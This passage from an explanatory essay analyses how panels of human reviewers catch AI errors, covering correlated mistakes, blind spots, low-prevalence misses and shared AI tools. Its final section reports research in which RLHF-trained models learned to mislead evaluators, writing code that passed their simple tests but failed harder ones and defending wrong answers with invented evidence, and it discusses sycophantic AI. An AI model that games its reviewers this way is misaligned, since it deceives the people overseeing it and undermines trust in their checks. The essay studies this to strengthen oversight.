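| Radiologists | 13 points | 6 points | 52% |
| Dermatologists | 13 points | 6 points | 54% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 17 points | 10 points | 41% |

(The reductions were calculated from unrounded figures.) Differences in false-alarm rates shrank similarly, and average catch rates rose. The smaller differences also help a clinic because a quorum based on costs works as intended only if the panel's rates are predictable.

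However, Kurvers and colleagues point out that when individuals are usually wrong, pooling makes groups agree more but makes them less accurate. If each physician has a 25% chance of flagging the ketoacidosis draft, two physicians will disagree about it 37.5% of the time. Two seven-person panels that vote by majority will disagree only 13% of the time, because nearly all such panels would send the draft.

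### Why people miss more faults when faults are rare

The rates in the worked example probably don't carry over to a base rate of 1%. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 AI scores (28%) before screening out unsuitable ones, so their experts saw errors often. People miss a larger share of the things they're searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, cites a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people looked for a tool in a display of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

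The effect appears in clinics as well as laboratories. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the mammograms over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed only 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but most of the missed cancers were clearly visible to someone.

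Such misses may occur because people become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from everything else. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. The studies also tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a draft for a missing warning.

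The distinction matters for the choice of quorum because a panel can compensate for reluctance to flag by requiring fewer flags. Suppose rarity makes the reviewers in the example more cautious, so that each catches only 25% of faults. If they can still tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before, their false-alarm rate would be about 3.6% under the standard bell-curve model of signal detection. A majority of three would then catch 16% of faults. The any-flag rule would catch 58% with about 10% false alarms, which is better than the original, less cautious reviewer working alone.

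In the cost formula, a lower base rate raises the number of flags needed, yet Marshall and colleagues conclude that the quorum should typically be below half when faults are rare. The results differ because the formula holds the reviewers' rates fixed, whereas Marshall and colleagues assume that each reviewer has already adjusted to the rarity of faults and flags only when her own evidence is strong enough to justify an alarm. Requiring a majority as well would count the rarity twice. A clinic therefore needs to know its reviewers' rates at the base rate they face in practice, which it can't learn from a test in which a quarter of the outputs are faulty.

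### Does pooling repair the low-prevalence effect?

Majority voting can make a panel miss more rare cases than its members do individually. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and majorities of seven missed more. When 25% or more were cancerous, individuals missed fewer than half, and majorities did better than individuals.

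Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and gave users feedback on those. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, individuals giving yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells, and pools of nine missed 28%. Raising the share of feedback images with cancerous cells to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

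Asking people for probabilities gave the lowest miss rate with the 20% feedback, about 9%, while false alarms stayed at around 3%. The researchers used the feedback images to correct each person's probabilities and then the pooled average. Before the second correction, about 75% of the images that the pool rated as 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous really were. A 50% cutoff for calling an image cancerous was therefore much too strict, just as requiring a majority to raise an alarm can be.

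Kunar and colleagues tested pairs of volunteers, none of them radiologists, on a laboratory version of mammogram screening. Pairs who worked in separate rooms missed substantially fewer rare targets than single readers. This was because combining their verdicts lowered the threshold for reporting a target, as we would expect from an any-flag rule, and not because it made them better at telling targets from healthy tissue.

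Adding known targets to the workload has a similar effect. Chen and Howe added images with targets to single readers' workloads, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, these readers had more hits and more false alarms than the two-reader system, with no convincing improvement in telling images with targets from those without. A clinic could plant errors among its AI drafts to help reviewers catch more real ones, but it would have to accept more false alarms, as it would with a lower quorum.

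Requiring fewer flags helps only if different reviewers catch different faults, and the evidence on this is mixed. Chen and Howe cite a 2007 baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which paired searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. Kunar and colleagues describe the benefit of pairing in that experiment as small, but note that the experiment didn't separate real misses from accidental key presses.

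How much a second reader helps may depend on why people miss things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and blamed lapses of attention. Two people's minds are unlikely to wander at the same moments, so a second reader should catch many of these misses. Faint targets are a harder problem. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched every display twice. They missed something both times on 17.8% of displays with a low-contrast target, compared with 4.8% of displays where both targets were easy to see. The same people searched both times, but if faintness caused the misses, a different person would probably miss the target too.

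## What happens to a panel when its members make the same mistakes?

If a clinic's second reader misses the same faint targets as the first, the second reading adds little. Most panels probably fall between this case and full independence. The error correlation, r, measures how strongly reviewers tend to be wrong on the same outputs. It is 0 when there is no such tendency and 1 when they are always wrong together.

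### The effective number of reviewers

In a large panel of independent reviewers who are each wrong 30% of the time, the share of members who are wrong stays close to 30% on every output. When reviewers' errors are correlated, that share varies much more from one output to another, and nearly everyone may be right about one output and wrong about the next.

The variance of the average measures these swings. Suppose each of k reviewers has errors with variance v, and every pair of reviewers has error correlation r. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

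variance of the average = [kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

For n independent reviewers, the variance of the average is v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of reviewers, which is the number of independent reviewers who would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers at the same correlation raises that number toward a limit of 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

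| Error correlation | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 7 reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

The formula also applies to automated monitors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used it to estimate that nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the parallel result for experts who estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales. It works out how many independent experts would leave a decision maker as uncertain as the correlated group does. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* by Broomell and Budescu restates the answer for equally correlated experts, and it is the same expression. Clemen and Winkler call the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein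 (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that one more correlated expert usually adds very little value. When r is 0.3, a sixth reviewer raises the effective number of reviewers from 2.27 to 2.40.

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better addition if she makes different mistakes. Broomell and Budescu restate a 1978 formula of Hogarth's that shows the trade-off for averaged estimates. Three judges whose estimates each correlate 0.6 with the truth and 0.6 with one another produce an average that correlates 0.70 with the truth. If their estimates correlate only 0.55 with the truth but 0.3 with one another, the figure is 0.75. (These are correlations between the judgments themselves, which accurate judges share partly because they are all close to the truth.)

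### What the effective number leaves out

The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that even for an average, the formula assumes reviewers' errors have equal variances, unless the errors are rescaled first.

Two imaginary panels each have three members who are right 70% of the time. Every pair on a panel has an error correlation of 0.3, so each panel is worth 1.9 independent reviewers under the formula.

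| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 40.6% | 44.1% | 0% | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| Panel B | 55.3% | 0% | 44.1% | 0.6% | 55.3% |

Panel A beats three independent reviewers, whose majority would be right 78.4% of the time. When its members err, either one is wrong and the other two outvote that member, or all three are wrong together. In panel B, when anyone errs, usually two members err together and outvote the third, so the panel does worse than any of its members would alone. These panels are the most extreme possible for the given accuracy and pairwise correlation, but they show that a majority's performance also depends on how often three or more people err together.

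Boland and colleagues (1989) and Ladha (1992) were among the first to extend Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes. In one later version, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, set every correlation beyond the pairwise ones to zero, and stress that this is a modelling assumption. For three equally competent jurors, their formula makes the majority more accurate than a single juror by

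p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3r).

If each juror is right 70% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the majority vote of a three-person panel is 8.4 percentage points more accurate than one juror, which is Condorcet's gain. At a correlation of 0.3, the gain falls to 0.8 points, and above one third the majority is less accurate than one juror.

A clinic that wants to estimate r should also do so separately for faulty and sound outputs, because the correlation of misses among faulty outputs is what matters for catching subtle failures. Reviewers in the EduPanel example missed 56% of faulty outputs and raised false alarms on 10% of sound ones. If 20% of outputs were faulty and reviewers' errors were independent within each group, their errors across all outputs would still have a correlation of 0.22, only because reviewers err more often on faulty outputs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement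 Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar distortion in repeated judgments by language models. Two models that appeared to have unusually high correlation no longer stood out when the correlation was calculated separately for correct and incorrect items.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

The best-known test of whether people who work separately make independent mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method delivers its promised reliability only if the versions fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments with multiple versions, now that language models have made programs easier to write.

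For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests. They then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests.

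Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests, a gap of about 100 standard deviations. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Programs from different universities, on opposite sides of the country, had failures in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others. The students also gave "surprisingly similar" answers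 when the researchers asked which parts had been hardest.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a majority of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the majority's failure rate would have been roughly one in a million, about 40 times lower than the actual rate.

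Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the students had followed a "casual programming process", that the task was too small to allow much variety, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before testing. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

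Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for variety than their own specification did.

Their reply gives one side of the dispute, but a later NASA-led experiment supports it. That team tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

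The original experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that application. The experiment doesn't give a correlation that would apply to doctors reading drafts, but it shows that people with varied backgrounds can make strongly dependent mistakes even when they work separately.

### When some outputs are harder than others

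A year before the 1986 paper, Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) explained how such dependence can arise without any contact between programmers. Inputs differ in difficulty, meaning that the share of all possible programmers who would write a program that fails varies from input to input. On any given input, programs by randomly chosen programmers fail independently, each with a probability equal to that share. Across inputs, however, failures tend to coincide because all the programs are more likely to fail on the harder inputs, just as doctors' errors tend to coincide on misleading cases.

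Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, a 60% chance. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually both land tails 26% of the time (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²).

For reviewers, let d be the share of possible reviewers who would get a particular output wrong. The probability that two randomly chosen reviewers are both wrong is the average of d², and

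average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The first term on the right is the value expected if errors were independent, so the variance of d is the excess. That variance is zero, and errors are independent, only if every output is equally difficult. Dividing the variance by m(1 − m), where m is the average of d, gives the error correlation r.

Small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter greatly when the target is very high reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, at most 10% of programmers would write a version that fails on any given input, and the average failure rate is two in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but their model requires 17. They chose the spread of difficulty for illustration because nobody had measured it. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture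 the whole pattern of shared failures.

The beta-binomial model is a compromise that needs only the average accuracy p and the correlation r. It assumes that each output has its own probability q that a reviewer judges it correctly, and that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The two parameters of the curve are

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/r − 1.

When r is small, s is large and almost every output has a q close to p. When r is near 1, s is near zero and most outputs have a q near 0 or 1, so reviewers are nearly all wrong or nearly all right. Given q, the reviewers vote independently. Averaging over all values of q gives the probability that exactly j of k reviewers are right:

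P(j right) = C(k, j) × B(j + α, k − j + β) / B(α, β).

Here B is the beta function, a standard integral. Adding up the probabilities for every j above k/2 gives the accuracy of the majority. Subtracting this from the accuracy of an independent panel gives the dependence penalty. With p at 0.7 and r at 0.3, the results are:

| Panel size | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy in the beta-binomial model | Dependence penalty (points) |
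|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.2% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.4% | 9.3 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 75.1% | 12.3 |
| Very large | 100% | 77.3% | 22.7 |

The accuracy lost to shared mistakes grows with the panel, because an independent panel keeps improving as reviewers are added while a correlated one nearly stops. The very large panel has an effective number of 3.3 independent reviewers but is slightly less accurate than three, so the effective number is a poor guide to accuracy here.

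The beta-binomial model and the pairwise-only formula also give different results for small panels. Under the beta-binomial model, when p is above one half, a majority is at least as accurate as one reviewer, however high the correlation r is. Under the pairwise-only formula, a majority of three is less accurate than one reviewer once r exceeds one third. Someone who knows p and r still has to decide which pattern of joint errors is more realistic.

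*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the beta-binomial model on juries of language models. Each jury consisted of repeated votes by one model on which of two answers was better. On the LLMBar dataset, predictions that assumed independent votes had a median error of 7.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.8 points for the beta-binomial model. On the PandaLM dataset, the median errors were 9.3 and 0.4 points.

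The correlations were very high, from 0.66 to 0.97 on LLMBar. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. With five independent voters who each had the same starting accuracy, it would have fallen to 43.1%.

This is good evidence that the model's shape fits such juries, but a fairly easy test. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the jury's own votes, so they weren't predicting how an unobserved jury would perform. Repeated votes by one language model are also interchangeable, as the beta-binomial model requires, while human reviewers differ in skill and in what they tend to overlook.

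Correlation pulls a majority's performance towards that of a single member, which helps when the majority would otherwise do worse than one person. If each reviewer catches 25% of a class of faults, the beta-binomial model with r at 0.3 raises the catch rate of a majority of three from 15.6% to 21.5%. Correlated false alarms also help under the any-flag rule. If three reviewers each have a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same correlation lowers the panel's rate from 27% to about 21%.

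### When nobody on the panel can see the fault

In the beta-binomial model, every fault has some chance of catching a reviewer's eye, so a large enough panel under the any-flag rule would eventually catch almost everything. A shared blind spot removes that possibility. Suppose a fraction b of faults is invisible to every member, and each member independently catches a share s of the rest. The any-flag calculation for independent reviewers now applies only to the visible faults, so the panel catches

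(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

If all reviewers miss the same 20% of faults (b = 0.2), and each has an independent 50% chance of catching any other fault (s = 0.5), one reviewer catches 40% of faults. When a single flag is enough, a panel of three catches 70% and a panel of seven catches 79%, but no panel can catch more than 80%. When a majority must flag the fault, a panel of any odd size catches only 40%, because the majority has a 50% chance of catching each fault that reviewers can see.

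The correlation between members' errors doesn't show whether a panel has this ceiling. In the blind-spot panel, the correlation between two members' misses is only 0.17. It is also 0.17 in a panel with no blind spot whose members each catch 20% of hard faults and 60% of easy ones, if half of the faults are hard. Each member catches 40% of faults overall in both panels.

| Panel size (any-flag rule) | Independent misses | Hard and easy faults | Shared blind spot |
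|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 79.4% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With three reviewers, the two correlated panels catch 71.2% and 70% of errors, and it would take more than 10,000 planted errors per panel to tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence. With seven reviewers, roughly 100 per panel would be enough. A clinic that plans to use panels of three could therefore learn more about their limits by occasionally giving the same faulty outputs to a larger group.

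The clinic's next step should depend on which of the two correlated panels it has. If the remaining faults are just hard to spot, more reviewers of the same kind will find some of them. If the faults lie in a blind spot the panel shares, the clinic needs a reviewer with different knowledge or a different kind of check. For example, a cell biologist would presumably have noticed the DNA replication error that every EduPanel expert first accepted.

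More training doesn't necessarily reduce the dependence between reviewers. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to individual programs and leave the shared ones, which reflect typical human misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off between the reliability of individual programs and the diversity among them. If the same happens with reviewers, a shared course could make each of them better but increase the proportion of their remaining misses that they share.

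### When everyone sees the same misleading evidence

Sometimes a panel fails even though every member reasons well. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf hadn't mentioned her flight, or anything else that suggested a clot. The draft would look more reasonable, and ten careful doctors who had only her message might all approve it.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share evidence. In the original theorem, each juror's vote depends directly on the truth, whereas in this model the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. Jurors are independent given the evidence, and each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer interprets the evidence perfectly but doesn't know the truth, so misleading evidence leads even that observer to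 the wrong answer.

They illustrate the resulting dependence with an outsider who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit. The outsider will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, an outsider who knew the truth would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

Let m be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and R the probability that the majority reads it as the ideal observer would. The majority is right if it reads good evidence correctly or misleading evidence incorrectly, so

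P(majority right) = mR + (1 − m)(1 − R).

As the panel grows, R approaches 1 and accuracy approaches m. If m is 0.9, no panel can be right more than 90% of the time. If each doctor also has an 80% chance of reading the evidence as the ideal observer would, one doctor is right 74% of the time, a majority of three 81.7% and a majority of seven 87.3%.

Earlier models of dependent jurors, such as Ladha's, usually kept Condorcet's limit. According to Dietrich and List, juries in those models still approached certainty of a correct verdict as they grew, though more slowly, as long as votes were not too highly correlated. When jurors share evidence, the limit is lower, and reading that evidence better only brings the panel closer to it.

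Shared evidence also limits what a unanimous verdict can prove. Suppose 1% of drafts are faulty and the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, for faulty and sound drafts alike. The odds that a draft is faulty start at 1 to 99. Evidence that points to a fault multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the probability of a fault to about 8%. A unanimous panel of any size can't raise it further, because all its members judge the same evidence. Under Condorcet's assumptions, enough unanimous flags would make the fault practically certain.

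Broomell and Budescu's model can quantify how strongly reviewers' opinions correlate when they use different evidence. In the model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues plus random error. Suppose one doctor relies only on a patient's description of her pain and another only on the swelling she reports. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.5 and the doctors read them without random error, the doctors' opinions will also have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated cues may partly explain why medical experts' judgments had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in studies that Broomell and Budescu cite.

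## Do human reviewers of AI outputs share blind spots?

Like the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, people who independently read medical scans make many of the same mistakes. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this harms a panel's judgments in two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China, all novices at reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a lecture and a short workshop, then judged whether each of 30 CT scans showed lung cancer, which half of them did. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or three years of follow-up.

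They divided the trainees into four groups of 84 and computed the majority verdict of every possible committee of three within each group (95,284 committees per group). In the group without AI help, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. If each member had kept the same accuracy but erred independently, committees would have been right 75.6% of the time. The dependence penalty was therefore 5.1 percentage points, and committees got only about a third of the improvement that independence would have given them.

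He and colleagues also calculated a common-error index. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in the same group got it wrong too, then averaged the counts over that trainee's errors. The average for the unaided group was 47 of the other 83 trainees. If errors had been independent, it would have been about 27 (32.2% of 83).

The index implies an error correlation of roughly 0.36. At that value, the pairwise-only formula predicts that a committee of three will do slightly worse than one trainee. The beta-binomial model predicts that the committee will be right about 70% of the time, which almost exactly matches the observed rate.

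Part of the penalty comes from the choice of scans, because the hospital's faculty picked ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ones. The penalty doesn't show whether any scan was a blind spot for every novice.

### What AI help did to shared mistakes

The other three groups had help from an AI system that was right on 25 of the 30 scans. One group had it only in the workshop, where it outlined the suspicious spot in ten practice cases, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements. Another had it only while judging the 30 scans, and the third had it both times.

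| AI help | One trainee right | Committee of three right | Expected if independent | Dependence penalty (points) | Cancers the committee missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 17.5% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 23.0% |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 21.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 9.1% |

AI help during the task more than halved the penalty. The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, suggests that the effect can continue after the help ends. Trainees who had the AI for only the first 15 scans had a penalty of 2.6 points on the next 15, compared with 5.2 for trainees who never had it.

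The evidence that help during training makes people err more alike is weaker. The penalty rose by only 1.3 points, while the common-error index fell from 47 to 41. The index falls whenever people make fewer errors, so it isn't a clean measure either. He et al. report that the differences in penalty are statistically significant, but their test compares 5,000 random regroupings of the same trainees judging the same 30 scans, so it can't show that new trainees or scans would give the same result. In the second experiment, a reduced form of training help also raised the penalty slightly, to 5.8 points.

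For catching failures, the last column matters more than the penalty. Committees with AI help during the task were right far more often than unaided committees, but they missed more cancers. The help made individual trainees less likely to call any scan malignant, so false alarms fell sharply, but the share of cancers each trainee missed rose from about 21% to 29%. Their misses also became much less correlated. Three independent readers who each miss 29% of cancers would miss about 21% by majority vote, and the aided committees missed 21.6%. Unaided committees would have missed about 12% if their members' misses had been independent, but they missed 17.5%. A panel can therefore catch fewer failures even as its members' errors become more independent.

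### Does a shared AI tool make reviewers err alike?

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, gives the usual argument for expecting pooling to help. It argues that the errors of human reviewers are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel when combined, whereas AI errors are correlated because models with similar training data are likely to share biases. The paper is about AI reviewers, but by the same logic, people who all consult one AI would adopt its mistakes.

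The hospital experiment shows why a shared tool need not increase shared errors. When the tool is right, it corrects mistakes that many people would otherwise have made together, but when it is wrong, it can lead them all to the same wrong answer. The trainees who had the AI only during the task went against it 23% of the time when it was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong, so they adopted only about a third of its mistakes. If they had always followed it, every trainee and every committee would have been right 83.3% of the time, and the dependence penalty would have been 9.3 points.

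The conditions encouraged the trainees to think independently. They could see the scan beside the AI's estimate, the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and the best performers won money. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment could also see the image, but wrong AI suggestions still misled most of the inexperienced ones.

A larger comparison puts the average effect of wrong advice between these two results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets that recorded people's judgments with and without AI advice, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. Its estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points on items where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Advice helped overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it also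 pushed people towards the AI's mistakes.

People also tend to make mistakes on the same items as the AI even when they haven't seen its answer. A second unaided person was right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first unaided person was right, but 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Items that an AI gets wrong are evidently hard for people too. If a clinic's reviewers make the same mistakes as the AI, the clinic therefore can't assume that the AI caused them, and removing the tool might prevent fewer mistakes than it hopes.

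A tool can bring reviewers' judgments closer together without leading them to share a mistake. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decision problems each, drawn at random from a set of 30, such as dividing money or updating a belief. They asked people which way they were leaning before some of them chatted with an AI. The chat narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations between people who had leaned in opposite directions. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer, so at least some of the convergence was towards the truth.

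Agreement can mean that a label is right or that the people and the AI share a bias. *JABER* (2026) proposes a label-checking procedure that updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments arrive and uses these probabilities to decide whether another opinion is worth collecting.

### Reviewing with the AI's answer in view

In the hospital experiment, trainees used the AI's prediction as an aid to their own diagnosis. When panels review AI outputs, they usually judge the AI's answer itself, and every member sees it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how well people judge such answers when they know that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

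In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and then answered again. The AI's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, below the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. They partly resisted wrong answers, moving about half as far towards the AI's answer, measured in log odds, when it was wrong as when it was right.

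Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better on the questions the AI got wrong, which are the ones that matter for a panel meant to catch AI errors. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

The 106 freelancers in the second study had much more time and better sources. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received AI-written suggestions on what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time.

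Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people may have gained confidence in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Alternatively, some of the questions may have been misleading to non-experts, who would then have found evidence for the wrong answer whatever they had read first. The study can't fully separate these explanations because everyone in its main groups had seen the AI's answer before searching.

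Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as the others, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 for people who had seen the AI's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main groups, and two scored only 50% and 58%.

The difference in spread could matter for panels. If most people score near 75% because they accept the AI's answer, their mistakes will fall on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, and a vote will correct few of them. People who search without the AI's answer could make more varied mistakes. But Recchia and colleagues didn't combine participants' answers into panels, and a group of ten is too small to settle the question.

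### Outputs trained for human approval

Reviewers' blind spots become more dangerous if training teaches a model to make errors that reviewers miss. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people, or a stand-in for their judgment, rate highly. A model can therefore earn reward for incorrect outputs that look correct, as well as for correct ones.

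Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the outputs of two small models, both now old, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. With a more general reward, based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, the error rate on question answering rose less, from 40.8% to 48.2%.

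An error rate of 58.5% means an accuracy of 41.5%. If every reviewer had that accuracy on every answer, and errors were independent, a majority of three would be right only about 37% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives about 40%, so in both cases a majority vote would be less accurate than a single reviewer.

The choice of rule matters even more for wrong answers. Evaluators approved 41.0% of them before training and 65.1% after, so a single evaluator's catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. If errors were independent, the share of wrong answers caught by a majority of three would fall from 63% to 28%. Under the any-flag rule, it would fall from 93% to 72%, but there would be more false alarms.

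Evaluators' errors in the programming task were not independent. Two evaluators' ratings of the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while the correlation between ratings and actual correctness was 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the ratings had in common, the correlation between two evaluators would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The extra agreement probably came from the way they tested. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. Adding a fourth or fifth evaluator who tested programs the same way would have helped little.

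Question answering had a similar weakness. The trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and the passages were several thousand words long, too long to read in three minutes. Evaluators with the same time limit would all have trouble telling when a quotation was missing its context.

Later work on models that please their users is more reassuring, although it covers a milder case. The AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured arguments for whatever the user was already inclined to do. When they instructed it to flatter and agree even more, people's views converged less, but still ended up no further apart than those of people who had no chat. Participants also found that version less useful. They also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery over time. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow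 for the flattery they expect. This is harder to do with a program that passes every test the reviewer thinks of.

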